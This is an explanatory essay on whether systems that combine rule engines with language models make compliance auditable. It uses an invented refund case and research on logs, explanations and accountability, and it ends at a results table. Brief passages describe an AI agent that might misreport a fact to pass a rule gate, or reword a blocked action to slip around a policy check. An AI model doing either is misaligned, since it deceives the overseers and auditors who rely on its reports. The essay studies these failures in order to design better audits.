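# Whether systems that combine explicit rules with language models make compliance auditable

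## How rule engines and language models are combined, and what gets logged

Banks, hospitals, shops and public offices work under norms, which are statements in a law, contract or policy of what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted. For decades they have helped themselves comply by using rule engines, programs that derive conclusions from explicit rules and recorded facts, the same way every time. More recently, many have also started using language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. A language model can read a letter, answer a question or choose an action for other software to carry out. In a hybrid system, a rule engine and a language model each do part of one task. Designers of such systems often promise that the record of applied rules will let an auditor check afterwards whether the organisation complied. Whether an auditor can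 do so depends on which part did what and what the system recorded.

An invented online shop gives a small case. Its agent, a language model with access to the payment system, pays refunds under this norm: a refund above 200 euros needs a supervisor's approval, unless the product is dangerous. A rule engine cannot run that sentence. Someone has to write an encoding, an executable rule or set of rules that stands for the norm. The shop's encoding has two rules:

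- **R1:** a refund is forbidden if it is above 200 euros, no supervisor has approved it, and it is not exempt.
- **R2:** a refund is exempt if the record marks the product as dangerous.

The engine permits any refund that no rule forbids. When the recorded facts meet a rule's conditions, the rule fires, meaning the engine derives the rule's conclusion. The chain of facts and firings, called the derivation, ends in a verdict that the action is permitted, forbidden or required.

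A written policy and the rule that encodes it are separate texts, and a single character can make them differ in meaning. *Understanding Cedar policies*, an Amazon Web Services documentation page about its rule language Cedar, describes a shop that limits refunds to "$500 or less". The rule printed beneath that description tests whether the amount is below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails the test even though the written policy allows it.

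### Why designers join the two

R2 depends on whether a product is dangerous, and the evidence for that is usually a customer's email, which a rule engine cannot read. Research on multi-agent systems, in which many programs interact, ran into this limit early because its norm-following agents used logical formulas that a designer had supplied in advance. *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield, 2024) called such reasoning brittle and proposed that language models should discover norms and reason about them. Hybrid designs keep the formulas and use language models to read the text. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) gives an example from drug manufacturing, in which a supplier writes to explain how it has corrected a fault. Somebody must then judge whether the correction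 addresses the cause, which a rule engine cannot do.

One reason not to let a language model do everything is that it can give different answers to the same prompt. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and most systems pick among them partly at random. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly gave 26 models from four vendors the same decision problems, in Korean. Responses varied, and some models were far more consistent than others. Wording also affects the answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested models on paraphrases validated for equal meaning. Models frequently answered the original question correctly but failed on a paraphrase, and in many cases the reverse happened.

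This instability varies and may be slight on simple questions. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), models from five frontier families gave the same yes-or-no moral verdict on both wordings in nine or ten out of ten pairs. Ten pairs are too few to establish a rate, and a short yes-or-no question is probably an easier test than a long rulebook full of exceptions. Even a model that rarely changes its verdict can't guarantee consistency as a rule engine can.

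### The model supplies facts

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes thirteen ways to combine a language model with executable rules. Four of them cover nearly everything a refund agent does, and the most important for R2 is "Model as Sensor".

When a document is waiting, a rule issues a request containing the text and a narrow question. A host, a program that runs beside the engine, calls the model, which returns statements, each with a value and a supporting verbatim quote. The host checks whether each quote occurs in the document and stores the whole answer as a "receipt". An acceptance rule then reads the receipt and turns a statement into a fact if the quote occurs and that kind of document can establish that kind of fact. Otherwise, it rejects the statement with a reason. A fact that enters the engine this way is a model-supplied fact. In the shop, the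 amount and the approval come from a database, and danger comes from the model.

*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) separates extracting facts from applying rules more sharply. The extracting model receives a schema, which lists the facts that the rules use, but not the policy itself. It fills in the schema from the user's query, and a solver then works out the consequence. For 94 of 300 questions about airline baggage fees, the rules allowed two or three outcomes because it was unclear which bag travelled free, so the researchers added an instruction to choose the cheapest.

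### The model proposes an action, and the rules admit or refuse it

Here the model chooses an action, and the software allows or stops it at a gate, according to the rule engine's verdict. Suppose the refund agent calls the payment system for 450 euros. The gate holds the call and passes its details to the rule engine, which derives a verdict. If the verdict is "permitted", the host executes the call. If it is "forbidden", the model receives the refusal and the reason for it, and can try something else, such as asking a supervisor. Handschuh and colleagues cap the number of rounds. They also check the model's announcement that it has finished against the rules, as they do any other proposal.

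AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a commercial gateway that intercepts an agent's actions and checks them against rules outside the agent's code, so the check does not depend on how a developer built the agent. The gateway refuses any action unless a "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. Sample code in AWS's *policy integration* attempts a refund of 750, which should be denied.

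Gates can have more than two positions. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, propose one for hospital coordination, for instance the transfer of a patient to a nursing facility. A language model drafts the referral. Deterministic checks then run in order:

1. permissions and privacy;
2. a source for every claim;
3. fit with the institution's policies;
4. completeness and internal consistency;
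5. the level of risk and a named human owner.

The result is approval, a request to revise, a veto, or escalation to a person. The system cannot approve if it interpreted free text with low confidence. Wu and colleagues have run the design on stored patient records through an operator's console, but not yet in live care.

### The model drafts the rules

In this arrangement, the language model drafts rules before any case arrives. Handschuh and colleagues give the model one policy sentence, such as a requirement of receipts for claims above 500 francs, and the vocabulary that a rule may use. A checker parses the model's rule, confirms that it produces only the kind of conclusion it is allowed to, and runs it on test cases that the model has not seen. If the rule fails, the checker sends a message back to the model, which tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. A person decides whether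 to adopt the result.

*PolicyGuard* (2026), a system that reviews documents against an organisation's policies, divides the policy into self-contained units, restates each as a controlled sentence, turns that into a logical formula and tests the formula on one targeted example. AWS converts policy text into formal rules for paying customers. In its documentation, a sentence that allows transfers of "less than $10,000" becomes a Cedar rule that requires the amount to be below 10000. Nair and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write their logic programs and report known gaps in some of the programs.

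When a language model drafts the rules, the record of an individual case contains little trace of the model, at most a version number for the rules. But an error in a drafted rule affects every case the rule covers until somebody changes the rule.

### The model translates questions and verdicts

Suppose a customer asks whether a shop can refund a kettle today. The language model maps the question to one operation from a closed list and fills in the order and product identifiers. If an identifier is unknown, a rule rejects the request and identifies the faulty field. Otherwise the rule engine answers, and the model puts the verdict and its reasons into words, a step called narration.

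Incoming requests and outgoing replies both need a check. *ABDA-NL* (2026), a tool for exploring legal-style arguments, shows the user the exact formal statement the model has produced from a request, and the user decides whether to apply it. For replies, Handschuh and colleagues have the host test whether the text contains the engine's decision word. They point out that this test is crude, because a reply that says "not admitted" also contains "admitted", and they advise using a separate field for the decision where one decision term contains another. A designer can also produce explanations without a model. *ABDA-NL* builds its explanation traces from templates, and they appear whether or not a model is running.

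### The rest of the catalogue, and its five invariants

The full catalogue sorts its patterns by what a designer has to settle.

| Group | Patterns |
|---|---|
| What crosses the boundary | The model supplies facts; drafts rules; translates; or selects passages that the rules then quote word for word |
| Who controls whom | The model proposes and rules dispose; rules steer the model step by step; rules criticise a reply and request a repair; rules decide what they cover and pass on the rest; the strictest verdict from any source wins |
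| The model's part in the reasoning | The model suggests hypotheses for rules to test; the model reviews the rules; the rules label and grade examples for the model |
| Over time | Rules govern what an assistant remembers and forgets |

Real systems mix these arrangements. In one step of the drug-manufacturing design by Rombach and colleagues, the rules steer the model, the model supplies a fact, and a failed check leads to a repair. When the process engine reaches this step, called "classify severity", a mediating layer prompts the model with the incident report, procedure excerpts and past cases. The model must answer minor, major or critical, and an answer of "critical" obliges the company to notify the regulator. If an answer breaks a constraint, the model gets a new prompt that names the constraint.

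Handschuh and colleagues require five invariants of every combination:

1. Model output is data. The engine never runs rules or code from a model unchecked.
2. The system stores each model answer with its date, prompt, model and inputs, so that someone can replay the run.
3. Rules determine which statements count, what happens next and when a task is complete.
4. Acceptance rests on evidence that rules can check, such as a quote that occurs in the source. The model's stated confidence is a stored number and nothing more.
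5. A failed call, a malformed reply, an "unclear" judgement and a logical "unknown" remain four different results.

These five are standards for good design, and a product that combines rules with a model may well break several of them. The catalogue grew out of one rule engine, FrameX, and its applications. Its creators also describe the common ways of breaking the standards, and they found that a model alone did as well as the hybrid on some tasks.

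### A policy that exists only in a prompt

The simplest alternative is to paste the refund norm into the model's instructions and let the agent act. Handschuh and colleagues call this "Prose Policy" and object that nobody can test it or tell from an answer which sentence the model followed. The first objection is slightly overstated, since anyone can run a prompt on a set of cases and count the errors. But nobody can test one sentence of the policy separately from the model that interprets it.

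*PolicyGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to the document reviewer of the same name, studies customer-service agents that are given their policy in the prompt. On an airline benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on about 72 percent of tasks. In some failures the agent carried out requests it should have blocked, and in others it took legitimate actions but skipped a procedural step. Adding an external checker raised the rate at which three frontier agents succeeded in all four of four attempts by 6 to 12 percentage points. The checker was itself a language model, so an external check does not require a rule engine.

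In *LedgerAgent*, Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to memory. When observations, tool results and policy are all in one prompt, an agent has to reconstruct the state of the case each time it acts, and it can retrieve the right fact but later act on a stale one. They keep the observed facts in a separate ledger and check them against the policy before any tool call that makes a change. Average performance rose across four customer-service domains.

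Nair and colleagues found the largest gaps between hybrid systems and prompting alone. They reworded each query in six ways, including giving it a frustrated tone or a misleading context. The open model GPT-OSS-120B, given the baggage rules in its prompt and no worked example, computed the exact fee for 38 percent of queries, and for 27 percent after rewording. When the same model only extracted facts for the solver, the figures were 100 and 98 percent. On income tax, the hybrid scored 31 percent and prompting scored 7 percent, which fell to zero after rewording. On workplace conduct, where the rules are short and the difficulty lies in judging what happened, the two methods tied at about 95 percent. The study's four models are open ones well behind the best systems of late 2026, so these gaps are a poor guide to how a frontier model would perform. The tie is more likely to last, because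 a solver adds little when the difficulty is in judging the facts.

However accurate a prompt-only system is, it can't provide an auditor with a log of which rules fired, because it doesn't execute any. It can log its instructions, the customer's message and the payment.

### One log entry: case 417

A useful log entry in a hybrid system records the inputs, the model version, the facts the model reported, the rules that fired, the verdict and the action. In practice, these are often stored in different places. In *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, Solozobov (2026) observes that model-serving tools log data about the model's run, policy engines log rule evaluations, and nothing obliges an organisation to connect them. He reviewed more than 25 existing formats, found none that covered the whole decision, and proposed a single record for each decision.

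Open Policy Agent is a widely used open-source rule engine. Its documentation, *Decision Logs*, describes entries that each contain an identifier, a time, the policy's revision, the input and the result. An entry can also list the rules that evaluated successfully, generally only if the policy's writers gave them identifiers. It has no dedicated field for a language model's version or for what the software did after the verdict. A developer can add the model's version to the input, which accepts any data, but has to remember to do so. The receipts of Handschuh and colleagues do record the model, along with the date and messages, for each answer.

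Suppose the invented shop has joined everything up. In case 417 a customer wants 450 euros back for a kettle that "looks dangerously ugly". The shop's log holds this:

| Field | Content | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time | 417; 14 October 2026, 10:32:07 | Host program |
| Input | Message: "I want my money back. This kettle looks dangerously ugly." | Customer |
| Shop data | Amount: 450 euros; supervisor's approval: none | Order database |
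| Model and prompt | Refund model 3.1; reading prompt 12 | Host program |
| Model-supplied fact | Product dangerous: yes; quote: "looks dangerously ugly"; quote found: yes | Language model; host checked the quote |
| Rule version | Refund rules 7 | Rule engine |
| Rules fired | R2 | Rule engine |
| Verdict | Permitted | Rule engine |
| Action | Paid 450 euros | Payment system |

The record marks the kettle as dangerous, so R2 fires and the refund is exempt. R1 forbids only refunds that are not exempt, so it does not fire, even though the refund is above 200 euros and no supervisor has approved it. No rule forbids the refund, so the verdict is "permitted" and the gate opens.

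The entries under "rules fired" depend partly on the engine. Cedar policies cannot refer to one another, so in Cedar the exception would be an "unless" clause inside R1. Refunds would also need their own "permit" rule, because in Cedar an exception to a prohibition does not grant permission. The log of the same payment could then list only the general permission, and not the exception that kept R1 from blocking it.

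In case 417, the verdict follows from the rules and the recorded facts, and anyone who runs version 7 of the rules on those facts will get the same result. But the shop still breached its norm, because the model recorded an ugly kettle as dangerous. The exception did not apply, and the refund of 450 euros needed an approval that nobody gave. If the model-supplied fact is changed to "no", R1 fires and the gate blocks the refund. The quote check did not catch the error because the customer did write the quoted words. An auditor who reads the quote will notice the mistake at once. If the shop had stored only "product dangerous: yes", the entry would look the same as one for a kettle that had caught fire.

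## What "auditable" means, and the argument that explicit norms provide it

Case 417 left the shop with a detailed log, but a norm had been breached. Whether its system is "auditable" depends on what the word means. Auditable, traceable, explainable and accountable are four different properties, and a system can have one without another, though people often use "auditable" as if it meant one of the other three.

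### Four properties of case 417

Traceability is the ability to link an outcome to what produced it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as reconstructing which artifacts, configurations and decisions led to a system's behaviour at a given time. Some standards define it more loosely. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes the software development standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which defines traceability as the degree to which people can establish a relationship between items such as a requirement and a test. The shop does well under both definitions because its log links the payment of 450 euros to an order, a customer's message, refund model 3.1 and version 7 of the rules.

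Auditability also requires that an authorised outsider be able to check the decision against the norm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for an agent's decisions and actions to remain "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties". Without the customer's message and the quote, the payment in case 417 could still be traced to the same order, model and rules, but no outsider could check the exception.

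Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) formalize this kind of failure in *Auditable Agents*. An auditor who applies a machine-checkable policy to a record can get three results: comply, violate or undecidable. They prove that the result is undecidable if a field that the policy needs is missing from every relevant step. They admit that the proof is not deep, but it means in practice that leaving one field out of the log's format can make a whole class of policies uncheckable, however many events the log contains. If the shop failed to log approvals, for example, nobody could check R1 on an ordinary refund above 200 euros. A missing quote is a harder case, because R2 needs only "product dangerous: yes" and a mechanical check would still return "comply". But an auditor could no longer decide whether the shop followed the written norm, which is about kettles that are in fact dangerous.

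An explanation answers somebody's question about why a thing happened. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) requires it to contain enough information for a person to verify it and object, not just to sound plausible. The shop's finance manager might ask why 450 euros went out without a supervisor's approval, and the software might reply "refund complies with policy". The case is auditable, since anyone with access to the full log could work out what happened, but the manager has no explanation. A proper explanation would say that R2 exempted the refund because the model had reported the kettle as dangerous, based on the words "dangerously ugly". She could check that, and she would object because those words describe the kettle's appearance.

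Her objection may still have no effect. The model's vendor might blame the prompt, the policy team might point out that its rules fired correctly, and the support team might never have seen the case. The shop would then lack accountability, because nobody would have to act even though everyone knew what went wrong.

### Who answers, to whom, and with what result

Researchers disagree widely about what accountability means. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) mentions a review of 217 articles about non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. Most definitions centre on a relationship in which one party has to give an account of its conduct and the other can question that account and act on it. The process has three phases: information, debate and judgment.

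A log mainly helps with the information phase. At the shop, the head of support might be the person who must answer, and the finance manager might be the forum, the body entitled to ask questions. The finance manager needs to be able to ask about things the log does not cover, such as why the shop accepted a quote as evidence without checking what it meant. Then there has to be a remedy. Cranefield and Oren list four types: correcting the error, penalising those responsible, compensating those harmed, and preventing a repetition. For case 417, the shop could ask a supervisor to decide the refund after all, and it could rewrite the prompt used to read customers' emails.

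Nian and colleagues define accountability more narrowly, as an auditor's ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility for violations. A good enough record could provide nearly all of that, but it could not provide accountability as Cranefield and Oren define it, because keeping a log does not oblige the head of support to answer questions. Their wider definition fits the designers' promise better, because a customer who hears that "someone is answerable" expects that person to answer.

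Cranefield and Oren also invent a case in which a robot complies with its norms and the result is still bad. After an earthquake, a delivery robot runs into an uncharted hazard and arrives hours late with supplies for the wounded. The human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. Its norm allowed a request only if its map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour. From a perfect record of rule firings, the operator would have found the faulty norm, but only someone with the authority to change it could correct it. Cranefield and Oren conclude that techniques for reasoning about norms are only part of what accountability needs.

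Sometimes breaking a norm is the right thing to do. A driverless taxi may exceed a speed limit because its passenger has a medical emergency, or because the road is empty and it can arrive sooner. A program that only detects violations would record both cases the same way. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that accountability requires the institution enforcing the norms to collect reasons as well as detect violations. In their design, every observed event opens a case containing the evidence, the agent's account and any justification it offers. If the justification passes a check against the evidence and the enforcement policy allows a waiver, the case is marked "breached, waived". The breach stays on record, the taxi is not fined, and the speed limit does not change.

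Slavkovik and colleagues have not implemented this conceptual design. They also assume that the institution makes no mistakes, and they leave the process for contesting its decisions to future work. That is a large gap in a theory of accountability, since a taxi owner whose good excuse was wrongly rejected would have no way to appeal.

### How designers make the claim

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) argue for explicit norms. They make the fair objection that most agents pursue goals and respect norms through one opaque decision procedure, so nobody can inspect, test or challenge the norms separately. Their architecture, GRACE, splits the agent into three parts. A "moral module" uses deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to derive which types of action are permissible. A decision module, which can be a language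 model, chooses a concrete action. A guard blocks the action if it fits none of the permissible types. Jahn and colleagues write that the split "guarantees auditable interactions between components" and lets people understand, contest and refine what the agent does.

They illustrate this with a hypothetical therapy assistant that starts with two rules, to protect private data and to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the module derives only a duty to protect it, and the assistant does nothing. A human overseer objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable harm. The module then adds a rule requiring it to report such harms and ranks that rule above the privacy rule.

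Then the patient sends the same message and asks the assistant not to intervene. Reporting the danger now conflicts with following his wish, and no priority settles the conflict, so the module permits both and the decision module chooses between them. The example shows how a person could find a missing rule and add it. It also shows that a derivation can end just before the most important decision, which the language model makes here.

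For now, Jahn and colleagues base their claim of "interpretability, contestability, and justifiability" on the structure of their design, and they measured nothing in this work. They point to two proof-of-concept programs and plan to evaluate a full implementation, including the quality of its justifications.

*PolicyLLM* is aimed more directly at regulators. It translates a written policy into decision graphs, checks them with Z3, a program that tests whether logical conditions can hold together, and enforces them on a language model's outputs. It records every decision in a hash-chained log, where each entry depends on a digital fingerprint of the one before, so later tampering can be detected. *PolicyLLM* criticizes the usual methods for not recording which rules applied to each output and whether the output met them.

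On a compliance benchmark, *PolicyLLM* reached a recall of 0.72 and a precision of 0.77, the best of ten methods, so it missed 28 percent of what it should have found, and 23 percent of what it found was wrong. On a separate benchmark it made no ungrounded claims, while the neural and retrieval systems it was compared with had rates of 0.20 to 0.55. These results measure compliance and accuracy, not whether an inspector could reach a correct verdict from the log. A hash chain would preserve mistaken decisions as well as correct ones.

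Research on normative agents, programs designed to act under norms, has paid more attention to explaining violations. *Normative Narrator*, by Neufeld and van Berkel, uses a simulated taxi that learns by trial and error and contains no language model. A rule engine counts the norms each possible move would violate and allows the taxi only the moves with the fewest violations. In the paper's example, a hurricane is coming and the passenger wants to go east to a hotel, but the taxi drives west to a shelter. When the passenger demands an explanation, the program gives a contrastive one, which compares the chosen action with the alternatives. It lists the facts and norms that apply to each direction, shows which obligations the taxi fulfilled or violated, and ends with the ranking that decided the choice, which puts safety before duty to the passenger.

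Neufeld and van Berkel measured the taxi's behaviour over 100 episodes. With the rule engine active, average total violations of the four norms fell from about 20 to about 14, and the taxi always headed for safety when it had to. However, it delivered only 55 percent of passengers, down from 98 percent. They showed one explanation and did not test whether a passenger or an auditor could use it. To create a conflict to explain, they removed a norm that permitted the taxi to abandon its destination in an emergency, which had been in force during the measurements.

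*Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) packages policies as versioned modules for a language model that supports compliance decisions, and tests them on 600 development tasks. The version with auditing scored a perfect 1.000 for audit completeness, but its answers were exactly right only 53.8 percent of the time.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) states the claim most carefully. A rule engine is deterministic, so anyone with the recorded inputs can reproduce its decision. An outsider can check the signatures on the facts, rerun the policy and follow the chain of log entries. This is correct, but rerunning the policy reproduces only the verdict.

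### The argument in five premises

Getting from a reproducible verdict to auditable compliance takes five premises:

1. The derivation explains the behaviour.
2. The facts were true, and the encoding matched the norm.
3. The verdict governed the action, and the system reported it truthfully.
4. The log is intact, complete and able to answer the question asked.
5. Someone can use the log to obtain an answer or a remedy.

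If all five hold, the log of fired rules shows whether the organisation complied, and somebody has to answer for any violation. If one fails, the organisation may still have complied, but the log cannot show whether it did, or nobody has to answer for a violation.

The derivation in case 417 explains why the gate opened, but not why the agent proposed a refund. Suppose two customers make equally good claims, and the agent proposes a refund to one and sends the other an apology. No rule in the shop's encoding covers apologies, so no rule fires for the second customer. The derivations can't help an auditor who suspects discrimination, because the agent made its choice before any rule was applied. A faithful explanation, meaning one that identifies what actually produced the behaviour whether or not it sounds plausible, would have to cover that choice too.

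Premise 2 is the one that failed in case 417, and a bad encoding, such as the Cedar rule for refunds of "$500 or less", can have the same effect. The auditor can still catch the mistake, but the record that R2 fired only helps her find where to look, and she has to read the customer's words and judge them herself.

Even a correct verdict may have no effect. If the engine returns "forbidden" but an employee refunds the customer through the payment provider's own website, the log shows the correct verdict even though the refund went through. A correct verdict can also be misreported to the customer. Suppose the engine blocks a refund because no supervisor has approved it, but the language model tells the customer that the shop never refunds kettles. The customer then has no reason to ask for a supervisor, so a refund that might have been approved never happens.

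Premise 4 requires that nobody has altered the log entries (integrity), that the system recorded every relevant event (completeness), and that the entries have the right content. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a system, AgenticRei, that checks an agent's actions against explicit rules, then logs the rule that matched and a fingerprint of the policy in force. The paper states openly that the system logs the names of attributes but not their values. In the shop's case, an entry would include "amount" and "approval" but not "450 euros" and "none". An auditor could establish which rules applied that day but could not rerun the decision.

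Missing context can be just as harmful. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email. A policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log shows only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent acted properly from the start or found a way around the policy.

Nian and colleagues list five things an audit needs: the action, its context, a decidable policy, a responsible party and trustworthy evidence. They argue that any of these can fail while the others hold. Their list overlaps with the five premises but has no clear counterpart to premise 2. This is because they take the machine-checkable policy as given and ask whether the record is enough to determine compliance with it. An auditor checking compliance with a law can't assume that the policy encodes the law correctly.

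Premise 5 depends mostly on people. The finance manager may have access to the log but no authority over the support team. A customer who was wrongly refused a refund may not know that a log exists. In both cases, the first four premises could be true and the error would still go uncorrected.

### What remains useful when a premise fails

Explicit rules keep much of their value even if part of the argument fails. The verdict in case 417 is wrong, but it is repeatable and depends on a single recorded fact. To settle the dispute, a person only has to decide whether the kettle was dangerous, which they can do in seconds.

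People can also review the rules before any customer writes in. A lawyer reading R2 might notice that nobody has defined "dangerous" and ask for a definition. If the shop then changes the rule, it can rerun its old cases and list the refunds whose verdicts change, provided it stored the facts that the new version needs.

Explicit norms can also help locate a fault. When an overseer objects to something a GRACE agent did, the moral module can check whether the action was among those it had permitted. If it was, the rules need revising; if not, the decision module chose an action that wasn't permitted and the guard failed to stop it. Jahn and colleagues have yet to show how reliably this works in practice, but an agent that mixes goals and norms in one procedure doesn't allow this check.

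### Overlapping rules, unrelated behaviour

There is some experimental evidence that the different parts of auditability really do come apart. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, divided auditability into six predicates, each with its own test:

- the record is unaltered and replays exactly;
- compressing the record loses nothing;
- the extracted rules cover new situations;
- two policies (here, learned ways of choosing actions) act alike in new situations;
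- rules combined from several agents perform well;
- estimates of how good each action is are reliable.

One of the two test tasks was CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. Liu trained eight small neural networks on it from different random starting points, then extracted rules from their training logs. He divided each of the four measurements of the cart and pole into four ranges, which gives 256 possible conditions. A condition and an action became a rule if the network had taken that action at least eight times under that condition, and in at least 70 percent of the cases where the condition occurred.

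The records passed every integrity test. More than a million recorded steps replayed exactly, and when Liu changed a single value in a copy of one log, the checking program rejected the copy at the first step. The rules also looked reassuring when Liu compared them across networks. The Jaccard measure, which divides the number of rules that two sets share by the number that appear in either, averaged 0.56 over all pairs of networks. In one pair that Liu examined more closely, with an overlap of 0.58, the two rule sets prescribed the same action for all 77 conditions that both covered.

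Liu then gave these two networks 10,000 new states, and they chose the same action in 51.4 percent of them. Always guessing a network's more common action would have been right 51.3 percent of the time, so the agreement was about what chance would produce. One possible reason is that the ranges are coarse, so two networks can share a rule for a range while differing on most states inside it. Another is that each network behaved almost uniformly in the states the other usually visited. On one set of 5,000 such states, one network pushed the same way 4,994 times. Liu does not claim to have settled which reason is correct.

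These were small control tasks, and the networks were not language models. Liu also extracted the rules afterwards to summarize what a network had done, whereas the shop's rules, R1 and R2, run at the gate and determine the verdict. His result is therefore a reason for caution about using rules to describe what a learned model will do when the rules do not control it. It is not evidence against a gate that executes explicit rules.

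## What a recorded rule firing explains about the language model

Unlike the rules that Liu extracted, the shop's rules controlled the outcome in case 417, where the 450 euros were paid because the engine returned "permitted". Premise 1 requires the derivation to explain the behaviour, and it holds for that part of the case. It is less clear whether it holds for the language model, because the model had generated its report of a dangerous kettle and its refund proposal before any rule fired.

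An explanation can sound plausible without being faithful, that is, without naming the real cause. Suppose a clerk refuses refunds to customers he dislikes and tells them that refunds above 200 euros need a supervisor's approval. The limit exists and applies to their requests, but it isn't why he refused. The usual test is counterfactual, changing only the supposed cause to see whether the behaviour changes. If the clerk would have refused the same customers a refund of 150 euros, the limit made no difference to his decision.

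### The verdict, the reported fact and the proposed action

The derivation passes this test for the verdict because it consists of the steps the engine took, so it can't include a cause that played no part. In case 417, changing "product dangerous" to "no" turns the verdict to "forbidden". If an auditor then lowers the amount to 150 euros, the verdict goes back to "permitted". Changing the customer's name has no effect, because no rule uses names.

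A recorded rule firing doesn't explain why the language model reported the product as dangerous. The derivation starts from "product dangerous: yes" and contains no step from the customer's message to that entry, because refund model 3.1 took that step. The quote may not show the reason either, since the model produced it together with the answer and the host checked only that the words occur in the message. The model may have reacted to the word "dangerously", reading prompt 12 may include an instruction to answer "yes" when in doubt, or the model might have called any kettle dangerous and then picked the nearest words to quote. The shop would need a different repair in each case, but the log entry would be the same.

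An auditor can narrow this down by experiment. She can give the model the sentence "This kettle looks terribly ugly", then "This cushion looks dangerously ugly", and repeat each several times because the answers may vary. The log makes this possible by identifying the model and the prompt, but nobody can run the experiment once the vendor retires refund model 3.1.

The derivation also doesn't explain why the model proposed a refund. The agent could have offered a repair or an exchange, or asked a supervisor, but the engine evaluated only the proposal it received. The verdict would have been the same whether the model proposed a refund because the customer asked for one or because every example in its prompt ended in a refund.

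How much a verdict explains about an action depends on how many alternatives the rules allow. If the shop's rules forbade everything except asking a supervisor, the derivation would explain nearly all of what the agent did. R1 and R2 allow every refund up to 200 euros, every exempt refund, and everything that isn't a refund, so they explain little of what the agent did. Similarly, the rules of the therapy assistant imagined by Jahn and colleagues ended up permitting both a report and silence.

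The reported fact and the proposal may also influence each other. If one prompt contains both the refund policy and the customer's email, the model can work out that reporting "dangerous: yes" would get the refund through the gate. It can also work this out from a refusal that is returned with its reason. If the model reports the fact to get the refund approved, an auditor would still find a correct derivation. Nair and colleagues' design largely prevents this, because their extracting model never sees the policy.

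### When a justification is enough

Designers can reply that an auditor can check whether the recorded reasons justify a decision without knowing what caused it. She does the same with human officials, since she rarely knows what went on in their minds. If the kettle had caught fire, the refund would have complied with the norm, whatever led the model to answer "yes".

This reply is correct for questions about a single outcome, though other questions do depend on causes. To decide whether the refund in case 417 complied, the auditor needs the amount, the approval and the actual condition of the kettle. Knowing why the model misread the email wouldn't change her finding.

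| Audit question | Are the derivation and verified facts enough? | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did this refund comply with the norm? | Yes, if the encoding matches the norm | Nothing |
| Would the rules have stopped it without the report of danger? | Yes | A rerun of the rules with the fact changed |
| Will the model misread similar emails next week? | No | Trials of the model on many altered emails |
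| Did a customer get a worse offer because of her name? | No | Trials with only the name changed |
| Should the shop repair the prompt, the model or the rules? | Only if the rules are at fault | Trials that change one part at a time |

The question about the customer's name is the most serious challenge to the designers' reply. A norm against treating customers worse because of their origin concerns what caused the treatment. If one customer gets a refund and another an apology, each offer might be adequately justified on its own, but the difference would breach the norm if the customers' origin caused it.

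Justifications also don't let an auditor predict the model's other decisions. A model that labels a product "dangerous" whenever the customer's email contains that word will be right about most burning kettles, and an auditor who samples only those cases will find every refund justified. She will learn about the fault when a customer complains that a kettle is "dangerously ugly" and the model labels it dangerous too.

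### Taking the rule away

Many compliance products don't run a rule engine. Instead, a language model receives a rule and a case and returns "compliant" or "non-compliant". The product can log the rule's text beside the verdict, and the entry will look much like a rule engine's, although no rule has fired. Whether the rule affected the verdict has to be tested.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, put it to five open models. They took cases from 20 domains, including data protection, money laundering, the EU's AI Act and the house rules of Reddit and GitHub. Each domain supplied 200 cases, except for one that had only 146. The models judged every case with its proper rule and then again with the rule altered, while the description of the case stayed the same. The researchers altered rules in three ways:

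- **Deletion:** they left the rule blank.
- **Swapping:** they put in a rule from a different domain, chosen at random.
- **Negation:** they turned "must" into "must not" and "shall" into "shall not", in the rules that contained those words.

Their sensitivity score is the share of cases, from 0 to 1, in which the model's verdict changed when the rule was altered. If a model gave both verdicts equally often and its verdict under the altered rule was independent of its verdict under the original, the score would be about 0.5.

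| Model | Rule deleted | Rule swapped | Rule negated | Overall score | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy with the rule deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.064 | 0.079 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.061 | 0.095 | 0.084 | 0.081 | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.076 | 0.103 | 0.065 | 0.089 | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.052 | 0.118 | 0.135 | 0.094 | 90.3% | 90.7% |
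| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 51.1% | 50.0% |

The four general-purpose models were right about nine times in ten, and nearly as often without a rule. Two of them did slightly better without it. Llama-Guard screens conversations for harmful content. Its developers trained it on a fixed list of harms, and Sadhu and colleagues put regulations into the slot meant for that list. Llama-Guard answered "compliant" almost every time, so its verdicts had little room to change.

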